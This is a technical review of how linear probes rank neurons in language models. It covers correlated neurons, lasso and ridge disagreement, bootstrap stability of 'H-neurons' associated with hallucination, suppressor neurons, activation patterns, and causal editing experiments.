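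The probing data can also make neurons correlated. Suppose one neuron responds to politicians and another to news writing. In the dataset, half the examples mention politicians and half come from the news, and the two properties are both present or both absent in 95% of examples. The properties then have a correlation of 0.9. If each property explains 90% of its neuron's variance, the neurons have a correlation of 0.81. In text where the two properties are unrelated, the neurons are uncorrelated.

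Even balancing the classes can raise the measured correlation between neurons. Suppose two neurons are independent within each class, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average that is 2 higher when the concept is present. Their correlation is 0.5 if half the examples are positive, but only 0.04 in ordinary text where 1% of tokens have the concept. Computing correlations separately for positive and negative examples removes this effect.

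The BERT results offer only partial evidence on how much correlation between neurons depends on the data. At a threshold of 0.3, clustering left between 2,556 and 2,573 neurons on the four word tasks, although one of them uses text from a different corpus. This suggests that the amount of correlation doesn't depend much on the choice of ordinary text, though the clusters themselves may differ. On the sentence tasks, clustering left between 4,949 and 7,328 neurons, but for those tasks the models had been fine-tuned and the activations came from one special token, so the data weren't the only difference.

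To find out where a correlation between two neurons comes from, a researcher can record the same neurons on a much broader collection of text. If the correlation mostly disappears, the narrow dataset created it. If it persists, it may come from the model, or the properties the two neurons respond to may occur together in most text. Examples that have one property without the other, such as mentions of politicians in casual conversation and news reports about the weather, help to distinguish these cases.

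A probe trained on the narrow dataset has poorly determined weights in either case. Adding examples that separate the properties makes the weights easier to estimate if the dataset created the correlation, but helps much less if the correlation comes from the model.

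## How far do neuron rankings disagree in experiments?

Correlated neurons can be ranked in more than one way, but only experiments can show how much the rankings vary. Some researchers apply several ranking methods to the same activations and compare the top neurons. Others repeat one method on resampled data and check which neurons rank near the top again. Only the second approach measures instability directly, since two methods can also disagree because they measure different things.

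Both kinds of study usually report Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons that two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two lists of ten neurons that share seven have a similarity of 7/13, or 0.54.

### Six methods on the same neurons

Fan and colleagues ranked the 768 hidden-state dimensions in each layer of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R using six methods. Three sort neurons by absolute probe weight, with a lasso, ridge or elastic net penalty and every multiplier set to 0.01. The fourth uses the difference between class means. The fifth scores how often a neuron's high activations coincide with the concept. The sixth fits a multivariate normal distribution, adding neurons one at a time. The concepts were 20 parts of speech and 13 semantic and phrase labels. For each concept, they compared the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons.

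On BERT, the neuron lists from the lasso and the elastic net overlapped by up to 64%, while the ridge list overlapped with any other method's list by at most 29%. These percentages appear to be Jaccard similarities, because random lists overlapped by less than 3%. At these list lengths, random lists should have a Jaccard similarity of 2.0%, while the expected share of common neurons is 3.9%. Two lists of 50 neurons with a Jaccard similarity of 64% share about 39 neurons, and two with a similarity of 29% share about 22.

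The average similarities for part-of-speech concepts show the same split:

| | Elastic net | Lasso | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-mean difference | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Elastic net | – | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Lasso | 0.52 | – | 0.24 |

Changing the penalty from lasso to ridge replaces about 60% of the top neurons, even though the activations, labels and type of probe stay the same. Some disagreement is expected because ridge spreads weight over correlated neurons, while lasso concentrates it.

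Ridge disagreed most with the other probes, yet its top neurons predicted best. Fan and colleagues trained a fresh linear classifier without a penalty on each method's top neurons and averaged its accuracy over all part-of-speech concepts and all layers of BERT:

| Neurons kept | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Lasso | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
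| Class-mean difference | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Random | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

A classifier restricted to ridge's top 30 neurons had a 5% error rate, compared with 7% for the lasso's top 30. This is evidence against Fan and colleagues' suggestion that ridge's top neurons may be correlated ones with redundant knowledge, and may not be the most predictive. If ridge's top 30 were mostly copies of each other, they should do worse than 30 complementary neurons. More likely, weak ridge spreads weight across the neurons in a large correlated group, so each ranks lower and neurons that add different information can reach the top. The class-mean difference instead tends to rank copies of one strong signal at the top.

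Fan and colleagues distrust classifier accuracy as a metric, partly because it favors methods based on classifiers. This bias could explain why ridge beats the class-mean difference, but not why it beats the lasso, which is also a linear probe.

### Agreement between methods is not correctness

Because nobody knows the right ranking, Fan and colleagues score each method by its agreement with the others. They merge the other five methods' lists into one, with more credit for higher places, and compute its Jaccard similarity with the list of the method under test. Their hypothesis is that neurons found by many methods are more informative. For part-of-speech concepts, the scores in a middle layer and the last layer were:

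| Method | BERT, layer 6 | BERT, layer 12 | RoBERTa, layer 6 | RoBERTa, layer 12 | XLM-R, layer 6 | XLM-R, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-mean difference | 0.550 | 0.515 | 0.589 | 0.580 | 0.590 | 0.497 |
| Elastic net | 0.544 | 0.391 | 0.495 | 0.380 | 0.531 | 0.373 |
| Lasso | 0.545 | 0.395 | 0.453 | 0.350 | 0.471 | 0.267 |
| Ridge | 0.405 | 0.360 | 0.491 | 0.510 | 0.446 | 0.455 |

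The class-mean difference has the highest score in every column, and Fan and colleagues call it the most consistent method. The elastic net and the lasso lose much of their agreement in the last layer. Most of this drop is sudden. On BERT, the elastic net still scores 0.512 in layer 11. (A simpler score that ignores the order within each list can't confirm the drop, because its published last-layer values for BERT and XLM-R are identical to three decimals for four of the six methods. That looks like a copying error.)

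Fan and colleagues propose that the drop occurs because neurons in the last layer are more strongly correlated. That would explain it, since correlation affects the lasso and the elastic net but not the class-mean difference, which treats each neuron separately. Differences in scale between neurons could also cause the drop, because they affect each method differently. The description of the experiment doesn't mention standardizing the activations.

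A high agreement score is weak evidence that a method has found the right neurons, because all six methods use the same examples and so share the same sampling noise. In the earlier group of ten neurons with correlations of 0.95, for example, the best neuron has the highest label correlation in only about 48% of samples. Whichever neuron has the highest label correlation in a given sample also has the largest class-mean difference and enters the lasso path first. The class-mean and lasso methods therefore agree on the top neuron, even though the next sample may well produce a different one.

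Part of the overlap between the lasso and the class-mean difference follows mathematically if both use the same scaling, though Fan and colleagues treat the overlap as notable because the methods look so different.

The voters are not independent either. Because the elastic net's two multipliers are equal here, its ridge term pulls less strongly toward zero than its lasso term for any weight below 0.5. When the lasso is the only voter, the elastic net scores 0.516 and the class-mean difference 0.449. When the voters are instead ridge and the two methods that use neither a lasso nor a class mean, the class-mean difference scores higher, at 0.265 to 0.229. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods could form a "lobby", and that a new method could get a low score for finding an entirely different set of neurons. They consider the second problem more theoretical than practical, but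 it is a practical one when neurons are redundant. If ten neurons carry the same signal, two methods can each correctly list five of them and have none in common.

The comparison also can't separate the effects of redundancy from those of too little data. The rarest concept, plural proper nouns, had 204 positive examples and as many negatives. Training used 70% of them, or about 286 examples for 768 weights. Four of the 20 part-of-speech concepts had fewer training examples than there were neurons. Since Fan and colleagues compared methods and didn't resample the data, we can't tell how much of the disagreement would remain with more examples per concept.

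### The original H-neurons study

The best-documented test of a single ranking on resampled data concerns "H-neurons", feedforward units that Gao and colleagues associate with hallucination (when a model confidently states something false). They asked six open-weight models general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset and sampled ten answers to each. They kept 1,000 questions that a model answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times without declining to answer.

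The probe's inputs aren't raw activations. For unit $j$ at token $t$, Gao and colleagues compute

$$\text{contribution}_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert h_t^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert}$$

where $h_t^{(j)}$ is the vector that the unit adds to the output of its feedforward layer and $h_t$ is the whole output. They average this ratio over the tokens that state the answer and, separately, over all other tokens. Each response therefore gives two training examples. Only the answer tokens of a false response count as positive, which steers the probe away from units that are active during any answer or throughout the response. For Gemma 3 4B, this gives at most 4,000 examples for 348,160 units.

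They then fit a lasso probe and call the units with positive weights H-neurons. They choose the penalty strength that maximizes the sum of the probe's held-out accuracy and the model's TriviaQA score with the selected units suppressed. Neither term measures whether a second run would select the same units.

On TriviaQA, classifiers based on the selected units were right on 70% to 84% of responses, depending on the model, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers based on the same number of random units. The gap was at least 14 percentage points in every model. On biomedical questions, which the probe had never seen, it was between 7 and 17 points. The one failure was on questions about invented entities, where the selected units of Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.1% and random units scored 50.6%. When Gao and colleagues scaled up the selected units, the models generally became more compliant, for example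 by accepting false premises more often.

These results show that the selected units carry much more information about false answers than typical units do, but they don't rule out other units that carry just as much. In Gemma 3 4B, Gao and colleagues selected about 0.01% of the units, or roughly 35. Suppose each of these had 20 near-copies that would serve just as well. These 700 substitutes would make up only 0.2% of all units, and 93% of random draws of 35 units would contain none of them. The random baseline would therefore look almost the same with or without the substitutes.

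A random baseline measures how widely a network spreads information about a concept. Fan and colleagues reached 81% accuracy on parts of speech with 30 random neurons out of 768, so a lot of that information is easy to find anywhere in the layer. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar comparison for probes that detect whether a sentence is grammatical. It uses a lasso to select hidden-state dimensions from all layers and compares them with the average of 30 random subsets of the same size. The random subsets also performed well, and the advantage of the selected dimensions grew as the subsets became smaller. Almost any selection by predictive power should therefore give a very small set a large advantage, whether or not the network contains near-copies of the selected neurons elsewhere.

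### The retest on Gemma 3 4B

Cavus and colleagues repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and looked for the substitutes directly. They trained separate probes on TriviaQA, the biomedical dataset BioASQ, and NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. For each probe, they ran three checks.

They computed the correlation between each selected unit and every unselected one, and counted how many selected units had at least one correlation above 0.7 in absolute value. They drew five bootstrap samples (random samples of the training examples, with replacement), fitted the probe to each, and averaged the Jaccard similarity over all pairs of fits. They also trained a ridge probe and counted how many of the lasso's units appeared in an equally long list of the ridge probe's top units.

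| Dataset | AUROC | Units selected | With a partner above 0.7 | Bootstrap Jaccard | Also in ridge's top list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.82 | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 0.97 | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 0.63 | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

Of the 22 selected units, 19 had a highly correlated partner outside the selection. A bootstrap similarity of 0.47 means that two runs with ten units each would share six or seven. For NQ-Open, a similarity of 0.45 means that two runs with four units each would share two or three. Overlap with ridge ranged from 0% to 25%.

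Cavus and colleagues conclude that the procedure finds units that predict false answers but doesn't identify a unique set of them. They think the results refine the original claim rather than refute it.

The selected units also differed between datasets. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Cavus and colleagues report that an overlap of four has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-17}$ under random selection. But random selection from 348,160 units is a very easy hypothesis to reject, since by the same calculation even one shared unit has a probability of only 0.0001. A more interesting result is that unit 4,146 in layer 16 appears in the TriviaQA and BioASQ selections for Gemma, and again in the BioASQ selection for MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model.

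Probes with different units still worked on each other's data. The NQ-Open probe had an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ, although it shared no units with the BioASQ probe. The TriviaQA probe reached 0.87 on BioASQ and 0.72 on NQ-Open. So at least two separate sets of units predict false answers to biomedical questions. We can't tell from the transfer results alone whether these sets are correlated substitutes for each other or carry different information that happens to predict the same thing.

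### What the correlations and overlaps establish

The retest's most direct evidence of redundancy is that 19 of 22 units have a close partner. Chance is unlikely to explain this, even though each unit had about 348,000 potential partners. With 200 independent examples and roughly normal contributions, the largest correlation expected by chance would be about 0.32.

The labels don't explain it either, although a difference between the classes can make otherwise independent units correlated. If contributions are roughly normal within each class, and neither unit alone predicts better than the whole probe, the labels can produce a correlation of at most about 0.65 on BioASQ. The limit is far lower on the other two datasets, where the probes are weaker.

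The way the contributions are calculated could account for some of the correlation, though. Every unit's contribution is divided by the length of its layer's total output, so when this length is small for a particular response, the contributions of all units in the layer tend to be large. If the numerators are independent, and the denominator varies as much relative to its mean as they do, two units have a correlation of about 0.5. Correlation from this source still affects the probe, because the contributions are its inputs, but it wouldn't mean the two units respond to the same thing.

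A correlation threshold of 0.7 is also low. For a pair of units it corresponds to a VIF of about 2, which makes the weights only moderately less certain. Cavus and colleagues report only that the 19 units' maximum correlations ranged from 0.61 to 0.97. At 0.97 the VIF is about 17, so it matters a great deal whether most of the units were near the bottom or the top of this range. They also give no figure for randomly chosen units. If most units in the model have a correlation above 0.7 with some other unit, the result reflects feedforward layers in general and is only weak evidence about hallucination.

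The small overlap with ridge is the weakest evidence of instability. In the earlier eleven-neuron example, the top two neurons under strong ridge are both copies, while a lasso fitted by coordinate descent selects one copy and the separate neuron. The two lists differ, but each could stay the same on every new sample. Low overlap therefore suggests that the neurons are correlated, but it doesn't show that either ranking would change in a second run.

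The bootstrap is therefore the only direct measure of instability, and it is rough. Its ten pairwise similarities come from only five fits, so they aren't independent, and with four units per list, each similarity can take only a few values. The cutoffs for concern (0.7 for both correlation and Jaccard similarity, 50% for overlap with ridge) are empirical guidelines rather than principled bounds, as Cavus and colleagues say. BioASQ misses the Jaccard cutoff by 0.01.

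Cavus and colleagues showed that the selected units have correlated partners and that the selection changes between samples, but they didn't check which units replaced which. This is the most important gap, because redundancy may not be why the selection changes. If a unit drops out in one sample and a partner with a correlation of 0.95 replaces it, redundancy caused the change, but if an unrelated unit replaces it, the cause was something else.

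### How closely the retest matches the original

The retest also used a different set of units from the one Gao and colleagues published. Gao and colleagues selected about 35 units in Gemma 3 4B, while Cavus and colleagues selected nine or ten on the same dataset. Part of the difference may come from the penalty, which Cavus and colleagues fixed at $C = 1$ instead of tuning it. They also counted units with negative weights, not only positive ones. The retest therefore tests the method, and its overlap figures don't measure how many of the original 35 or so units would be selected again on a new sample.

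Cavus and colleagues describe their labeling as stricter because they label whole responses and keep only questions with ten correct or ten incorrect answers. Gao and colleagues had applied the same ten-out-of-ten rule, so the change is smaller than it sounds. The two groups differ more in how they treat refusals. Gao and colleagues excluded questions that the model declined to answer, while Cavus and colleagues count an explicit refusal as an incorrect answer. Their "hallucinated" class may therefore include questions that the model answered with "I don't know", and a probe trained on these labels could select units related to refusal.

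The stability checks cover only one model. MedGemma, the only other model in the retest, is closely related to it and appears only in the comparisons of prediction, intervention and overlap. The interventions had a statistically significant effect that random units from the same layers didn't reproduce, but it was much smaller than in the original study. Cavus and colleagues attribute the smaller effect partly to the labeling and partly to the use of fewer units.

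In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained lasso probes on five other models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They used 1,000 questions from each of six domains and repeated every fit with five random seeds. Across 60 combinations of model, domain and prompting style, the Jaccard similarity averaged 0.467 and ranged from 0.351 to 0.640. This is close to the retest's figures for TriviaQA and NQ-Open, so the moderate overlap doesn't seem to be specific to Gemma.

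The cause of the disagreement depends on what the seed changed. The lasso solution is almost always unique for continuous inputs, so if the seed affected only the solver, a similarity of 0.467 means that many fits stopped before converging. If the seed also changed the training examples or the penalty chosen by cross-validation, the figure is closer to a bootstrap measure of stability. Vaddi and Vaddi take the moderate agreement as confirmation that the units reflect real signal. They are probably right, since the agreement is far above chance, but a list that changes by a third or more between seeds is poor evidence for any particular unit on it.

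Vaddi and Vaddi's probes transferred less well than those in the retest, with average AUROC falling from 0.783 within a domain to 0.563 across domains. The three datasets in the retest all contain factual questions, whereas Vaddi and Vaddi also included moral judgments, financial sentiment and the detection of vulnerable code. A wrong answer in those tasks may have little in common with a false answer to a trivia question.

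### Weak signals and few examples

Similar Jaccard figures can arise with no correlation between neurons. In a linear probe with uncorrelated, standardized neurons, the lasso selects exactly those whose covariance with the label exceeds the penalty strength. Suppose 16 uncorrelated neurons have true covariances slightly above this threshold, so that each passes it in 64% of samples. An average sample then selects about ten of them. Two samples share about 6.6 neurons, and about 13.9 appear in at least one of the two, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.47, the same as on TriviaQA. With 1,000 examples, a neuron passes at this rate if its true covariance is only about 0.01 above the threshold.

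In this example, the list is unstable because the signals are weak relative to the sampling noise. More data would stabilize it much faster than it would a list of near-copies. Cavus and colleagues discarded every question with mixed answers, so their probes had few examples per unit, and many units may have been close to the threshold.

The differences between their datasets support this explanation at least as much as they support redundancy. BioASQ is the most stable of the three datasets and has by far the strongest signal. If correlation were the main cause of instability, BioASQ should be less stable than TriviaQA, because all of its selected units have a close partner, compared with only 70% of TriviaQA's. Stability follows the strength of the signal here, but three datasets are too few to be conclusive, and the share of units above a cutoff is a crude measure of correlation.

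The probe trained on NQ-Open had an AUROC of 0.63 on NQ-Open in one run and 0.70 in another, while the probe trained on TriviaQA reached 0.72 on the same task. So some units predicted false answers on NQ-Open better than the ones its own probe selected. That probe probably missed them because it had too few examples or noisy labels.

A lasso selection can be much more stable with more data per neuron. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) trained lasso probes to tell human writing from the output of six text generators. The inputs were 9,216 hidden-state dimensions, 768 from each of BERT's 12 layers, and each generator had 7,500 examples. Over 15 fits per generator, the mean Jaccard similarity between selections was between 0.67 and 0.76.

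| Study | Inputs to the probe | What changed between fits | Mean Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavus and colleagues | 348,160 feedforward units | bootstrap sample | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | feedforward units of all layers | random seed | 0.35 to 0.64 |
| Blicharz and Grunwald | 9,216 hidden-state dimensions | cross-validation split and seed | 0.67 to 0.76 |

These figures aren't strictly comparable. In the BERT study, any two training sets shared 75% to 80% of their examples, whereas two bootstrap samples typically share only about 63% of their distinct examples. Blicharz and Grunwald also chose the penalty strength and sample size that maximized the Jaccard similarity for the least stable generator while still selecting at least 50 neurons. Their result shows how stable a selection can become when researchers tune for stability, which the hallucination studies didn't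 do.

Within the BERT study, signal strength explains only part of the variation in similarity. For five of the six generators, detection accuracy and similarity rise together, from 95.9% and 0.67 for GPT-2 text to 98.8% and 0.76 for GPT-4 text. Text from the sixth, Cohere's Command model, was the hardest to detect at 90.5%, yet its similarity was 0.75.

The neurons in the BERT study are also redundant. When Blicharz and Grunwald replaced the selected neurons' activations with their training averages, a ridge probe that used all 9,216 neurons kept most of its accuracy, so the remaining neurons carried enough information to detect the text. The lasso had still selected largely the same neurons in each fit. Given enough examples, it will select a neuron every time if that neuron has even a small but consistent advantage over its near-copies.

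## Does a neuron's weight show what the neuron encodes or does?

Even if a neuron's weight were the same in every run, it would bear only on whether the probe needs that neuron given all the others. It would not show whether the neuron carries information about the concept or whether the language model uses the neuron to produce its output.

For a linear probe without a penalty, there is an exact formula for how much the probe needs a neuron. If a researcher removes standardized neuron $j$ and refits the probe, the mean squared error on the training data rises by

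$$\frac{w_j^2}{\mathrm{VIF}_j}$$

Removing a neuron with a weight of 0.3 raises the error by 0.09 if the neuron is uncorrelated with the rest. If the neuron has the same weight but also a partner with a correlation of 0.99, its VIF is about 50 and removing it raises the error by only 0.002. So even as a measure of how much the probe depends on a neuron, the weight is misleading unless one also knows how well the other neurons predict that neuron.

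How informative a neuron is about the target can differ greatly from how much a probe needs it, as two pairs of neurons show. In both, the target is a signal $s$ with variance 1. In the first pair, one neuron equals $s$ and the other is a noisy copy, $s + e$, where $e$ is independent noise with variance 1. In the second pair, neuron A equals $s + d$ and neuron B equals $d$, where $d$ is a distractor with variance 4 that is unrelated to the target.

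| Neuron | Correlation with the target | Standardized weight | Explained variance lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| $s + e$ (noisy copy) | 0.71 | 0 | 0% |
| A $= s + d$ | 0.45 | 2.24 | 100% |
| B $= d$ (suppressor) | 0 | −2.00 | 80% |

### Informative neurons with a weight of zero

In the eleven-neuron example, coordinate descent gave nine perfect copies of the main signal a weight of zero. Another solver would have given them some weight, so a researcher could discover the problem by comparing solvers. The problem is harder to detect with the noisy copy in the table. Its correlation with the target is 0.71, but it adds no information about the target beyond what the cleaner neuron provides. Its best weight is therefore exactly zero even without a penalty, and more data only makes that estimate more precise. The neuron still encodes the concept despite its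 stable zero weight.

### Large weights on neurons without the signal

Conversely, a neuron can get a large weight without encoding the feature the probe detects. Suppose that neuron A responds to both verbs and a word's position in the sentence, while neuron B responds only to position. The probe can recover the verb signal by subtracting B from A, so the best weights in the original units are 1 for A and −1 for B. B, called a suppressor neuron, gets a large weight because it cancels noise in A, although B alone is useless for finding verbs.

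Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give a brain-imaging example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, in which one recording channel contains a signal plus heartbeat noise and another contains only the heartbeat. They point out that nonzero weights on both channels show only that at least one of them contains the signal. They warn that a surgeon who relied on classifier weights could cut in the wrong place and miss the right place.

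In the second example, the classifier gives the channel without the signal twice the weight of the channel with it. The two classes have means of 1.5 and −1.5 on the first channel and identical means on the second, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. Using the first channel alone, the classifier would label about 93% of examples correctly, compared with about 99% using both.

The factor of two depends on scale, though. The second channel varies much less than the first, and after standardization its weight is only 43% of the first channel's. In general, when a linear probe without a penalty is fit to two standardized neurons with correlation $\rho$, and only one of them is correlated with the target, the magnitude of the suppressor's weight is $|\rho|$ times that of the informative neuron's, so it can come close but can't exceed it.

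That limit disappears when several neurons share the signal. Suppose ten neurons each equal $s + d$ plus independent noise with variance 0.5, where $d$ now has variance 1, and an eleventh neuron equals $d$. The best probe averages the ten and subtracts the eleventh. Each of the ten gets a standardized weight of 0.15, and the suppressor gets −0.95. A ranking by absolute weight puts the only uninformative neuron first, ahead of ten neurons that each have a correlation of 0.63 with the target.

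Common penalties don't reliably prevent this. With a lasso penalty of 0.1, the suppressor still has a weight of −0.61, against 0.11 for each of the others. With ridge, it ranks first until the penalty strength passes about 5.3. Dilution and suppression reinforce each other here because the ten informative neurons split one weight among them, while the suppressor alone carries the weight that cancels their shared noise.

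### From weights to an activation pattern

Haufe and colleagues call a model backward if it computes the concept from the activations, as a probe does, and forward if it describes how the activations vary with the concept. They argue that only the forward model shows where a signal is present, and they derive a way to convert one into the other.

Let $o = w^\top x$ be the probe's output, with the activations $x$ centered so that each neuron has mean zero. The forward model is

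$$x = a\,o + \varepsilon$$

where $a$ has one entry per neuron and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the activations that is uncorrelated with $o$. Multiplying both sides by $o$ and averaging over examples removes $\varepsilon$. The left side becomes the covariance of each neuron with the output, which is $\Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This gives

$$\Sigma w = a\,\mathrm{Var}(o), \qquad a = \frac{\Sigma w}{\mathrm{Var}(o)}$$

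The divisor is the same for every neuron, so $\Sigma w$ is enough for a ranking. This vector is the probe's activation pattern. For neurons A and B,

$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The pattern correctly shows the signal in A and not in B. If the neurons are standardized and uncorrelated, $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix and the pattern equals the weights. Haufe and colleagues say that real brain recordings hardly ever have uncorrelated channels. Given the redundancy in language models, we shouldn't expect their neurons to be uncorrelated either.

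The pattern is also the same however the weight is divided among copies. It depends only on how each neuron varies with the probe's output, so two sets of weights that make the same predictions have the same pattern. In the eleven-neuron example with a lasso strength of 0.1, every copy has a pattern value of 0.9 and the separate neuron has 0.2, whether one copy has all the weight or all ten share it.

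The derivation assumes a linear relationship and an $\varepsilon$ that is uncorrelated with the output. The second assumption is harmless, because some choice of $a$ always satisfies it. The main risk is that the output may represent the concept poorly. If A and B are standardized and the ridge strength is 1, the penalty shrinks B's weight to half of A's in the original units. The output is then proportional to $s + 0.5d$, so some of the distractor remains. Its covariances with A and B are in the ratio 3 to 2, so B still appears to carry the signal. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern is only as good as the model it comes from.

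The brain-imaging paper *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* draws the same distinction when it predicts people's ages from brain connectivity. The pattern relates each connection to the predicted age, not the actual age. The class-mean difference avoids this problem because it uses the true labels. The two approaches agree for least squares without a penalty, because each neuron's covariance with the predictions then equals its covariance with the labels.

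### Weights and patterns in two language models

Mehrafarin and Konstas found that ridge weights varied far more between versions of a probe than the class-mean difference did. They also compared both with the activation pattern. Their 150 probes cover 25 tasks, three layers and two models. All figures are median cosines, with LLaMA 3.1 8B first and Qwen 2.5 7B second. The last column compares the two least similar of each probe's five versions.

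| Vector | Cosine with the pattern | Cosine between the least similar versions |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | 0.30 / 0.23 | 0.82 / 0.84 |
| Activation pattern | – | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Class-mean difference | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 |

Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that the direction separating the classes is a stable property of each task and layer. They build directions from class means rather than probe weights, citing Haufe and colleagues as their reason.

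The near-perfect match between the pattern and the class-mean difference is largely a mathematical consequence of fitting the probe well, so it doesn't independently confirm that either vector is right. In an unpenalized logistic probe, each neuron's covariance with the predicted probabilities exactly equals its covariance with the labels. The pattern uses log-odds instead of probabilities, and these probes had a penalty, so the match isn't exact, but we should still expect a cosine near 1.

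Differences in scale between neurons could account for some of the low cosines between weights and patterns that Mehrafarin and Konstas attribute to noise cancellation. They convert the weights back to the activations' original units before comparing, which divides each weight by its neuron's standard deviation, while the pattern grows with the standard deviation. If all neurons were uncorrelated and had equal standardized weights, but half had a standard deviation of 1 and half of 5, the cosine between weights and pattern would be only 0.38.

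Mehrafarin and Konstas also chose the strength of the ridge penalty separately for each version, from eight values between $10^{-4}$ and $10^3$. If two versions ended up with different penalties, their weights would differ partly because of the penalties and not only because of the questions.

These cosines describe whole directions, not neuron ranks. Take the two standardized neurons with a correlation of 0.99 and two plausible sets of estimated weights:

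| | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, sample 1 | 0.520 | −0.020 |
| Weights, sample 2 | 0.080 | 0.420 |
| Pattern, sample 1 | 0.500 | 0.495 |
| Pattern, sample 2 | 0.496 | 0.499 |

The two neurons swap order both in the weight vectors, which have a cosine of 0.15, and in the patterns, which have a cosine above 0.999. The pattern is more informative because it shows that the neurons are nearly tied, but ranking neurons by it would still put these two in an unstable order. Conversely, two weight vectors with a cosine of 0.82 could have the same top ten neurons if the differences lie in thousands of smaller weights. Mehrafarin and Konstas don't report how many top neurons the versions share.

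### Does the model use the neuron?

Neither weights nor patterns show whether the language model uses a neuron, because both come from activations and labels alone. What a neuron does also depends on its outgoing weights. In a feedforward layer, unit $j$ adds its activation $a_j$ times a fixed vector $u_j$ to the hidden state. If later layers then raise the score of some word in proportion to the hidden state's component along a direction $r$, the unit changes that score by

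$$a_j\,(r \cdot u_j)$$

Suppose two units have an activation of 3 on the same token, with $r \cdot u_j$ equal to 2 for one and 0 for the other. The first raises the word's score by 6 and the second doesn't change it. If their activations match on every input, no probe trained on those activations can tell them apart. (Real later layers are nonlinear, so a unit's effect also depends on what the rest of the network is doing.)

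Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, studied a small recurrent network that predicts a chaotic time series. They removed many combinations of neurons to measure each neuron's average contribution to the output, known in game theory as its Shapley value. Some neurons had very similar activity but made very different contributions. One neuron made a large contribution even though its activity stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007. Across 50 random seeds, neurons with larger weights in the output layer tended to have a larger effect relative to their activity. The network is much simpler than a transformer, but transformers also have outgoing weights.

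To find out which neurons a language model uses, one has to change them and watch the output. Antverg and Belinkov did this with hidden-state dimensions in layers 2, 7 and 12 of a multilingual BERT and of XLM-R. They compared neuron rankings based on probe weights, on differences between class means (which requires no probe), and on a Gaussian classifier. Setting the top neurons to zero was uninformative. In layer 2, they could usually zero about 400 of the 768 neurons without affecting the predicted words, and no ranking stood out.

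They then tried to change one grammatical attribute, such as tense, while keeping the word otherwise the same. They shifted each selected neuron's activation by a multiple of the difference between its average activation for the desired value and for the current one. The multiple was 8 for the top neuron and fell to zero for the last. An edit succeeded if the model predicted, for example, "made" instead of "makes". For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 neurons in the probe-free ranking succeeded on 37% of words, while setting them to zero succeeded on none.

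Antverg and Belinkov tested eight combinations of language and attribute in three layers, for 24 comparisons per model. In multilingual BERT, the probe-free ranking had a higher success rate than probe weights in 19 of the 24 and needed fewer neurons in 20. In XLM-R, it was ahead in only 11, probe weights were ahead in 8, and 5 were ties. Probe weights did better on English tense in every layer of both models. They conclude that the probe-free ranking tends to select more neurons that the model uses, and that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses, but the two are not the same.

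The Gaussian ranking supports that conclusion most clearly. Of the three rankings, it was the best at picking small sets of neurons for prediction, but usually the worst at picking neurons to edit.

The comparison between probe weights and class means is less fair, because the edit uses class means. A neuron with a large class-mean difference ranks high in the probe-free ranking, and the edit also changes its activation the most. The edit doesn't change the activation of a pure suppressor, which has the same mean in both classes, so this experiment can't show whether the model uses it. Edits based on the probe-free ranking also caused more unintended errors, as we would expect from larger edits. A fairer comparison would change every selected neuron's activation by the same number of standard deviations.

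A stable direction isn't necessarily one the model uses, either. Mehrafarin and Konstas rotated a hidden state toward a direction built separately for each question, and raised LLaMA's average accuracy from 46% to 85%. When they averaged these directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%. This is a reason not to assume that a model uses a direction just because classes differ consistently along it, although the averaged direction isn't exactly the class-mean difference, since it subtracts only half of one mean.

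Image classifiers show a similar gap between what a probe can decode and what the network relies on. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, divided the units in each layer of four image networks into 16 equal groups, based on how active the units were overall and how much more active they were on one class of image than on others. They trained a probe on each group to detect the class, then silenced the group and measured how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

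Probes did well on units that respond strongly to the class and on units that respond strongly to everything else, but silencing the second kind had no effect on recognizing the class. In all four networks, silencing units that were both selective for the class and highly active had the largest effects, although in two networks silencing some other groups also had large effects. Hayne and colleagues describe a weak relationship between the units that probes identify and the units that affect recognition when silenced.

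The method partly explains this result. A unit that responds to everything except junco birds is already nearly inactive on pictures of juncos, so setting it to zero there changes little. The network may still use that unit to avoid classifying other pictures as juncos, which the test didn't measure. Hayne and colleagues also compared the accuracy of probes on whole groups of units rather than the weights within one probe, so their result is only indirect evidence about rankings by weight.

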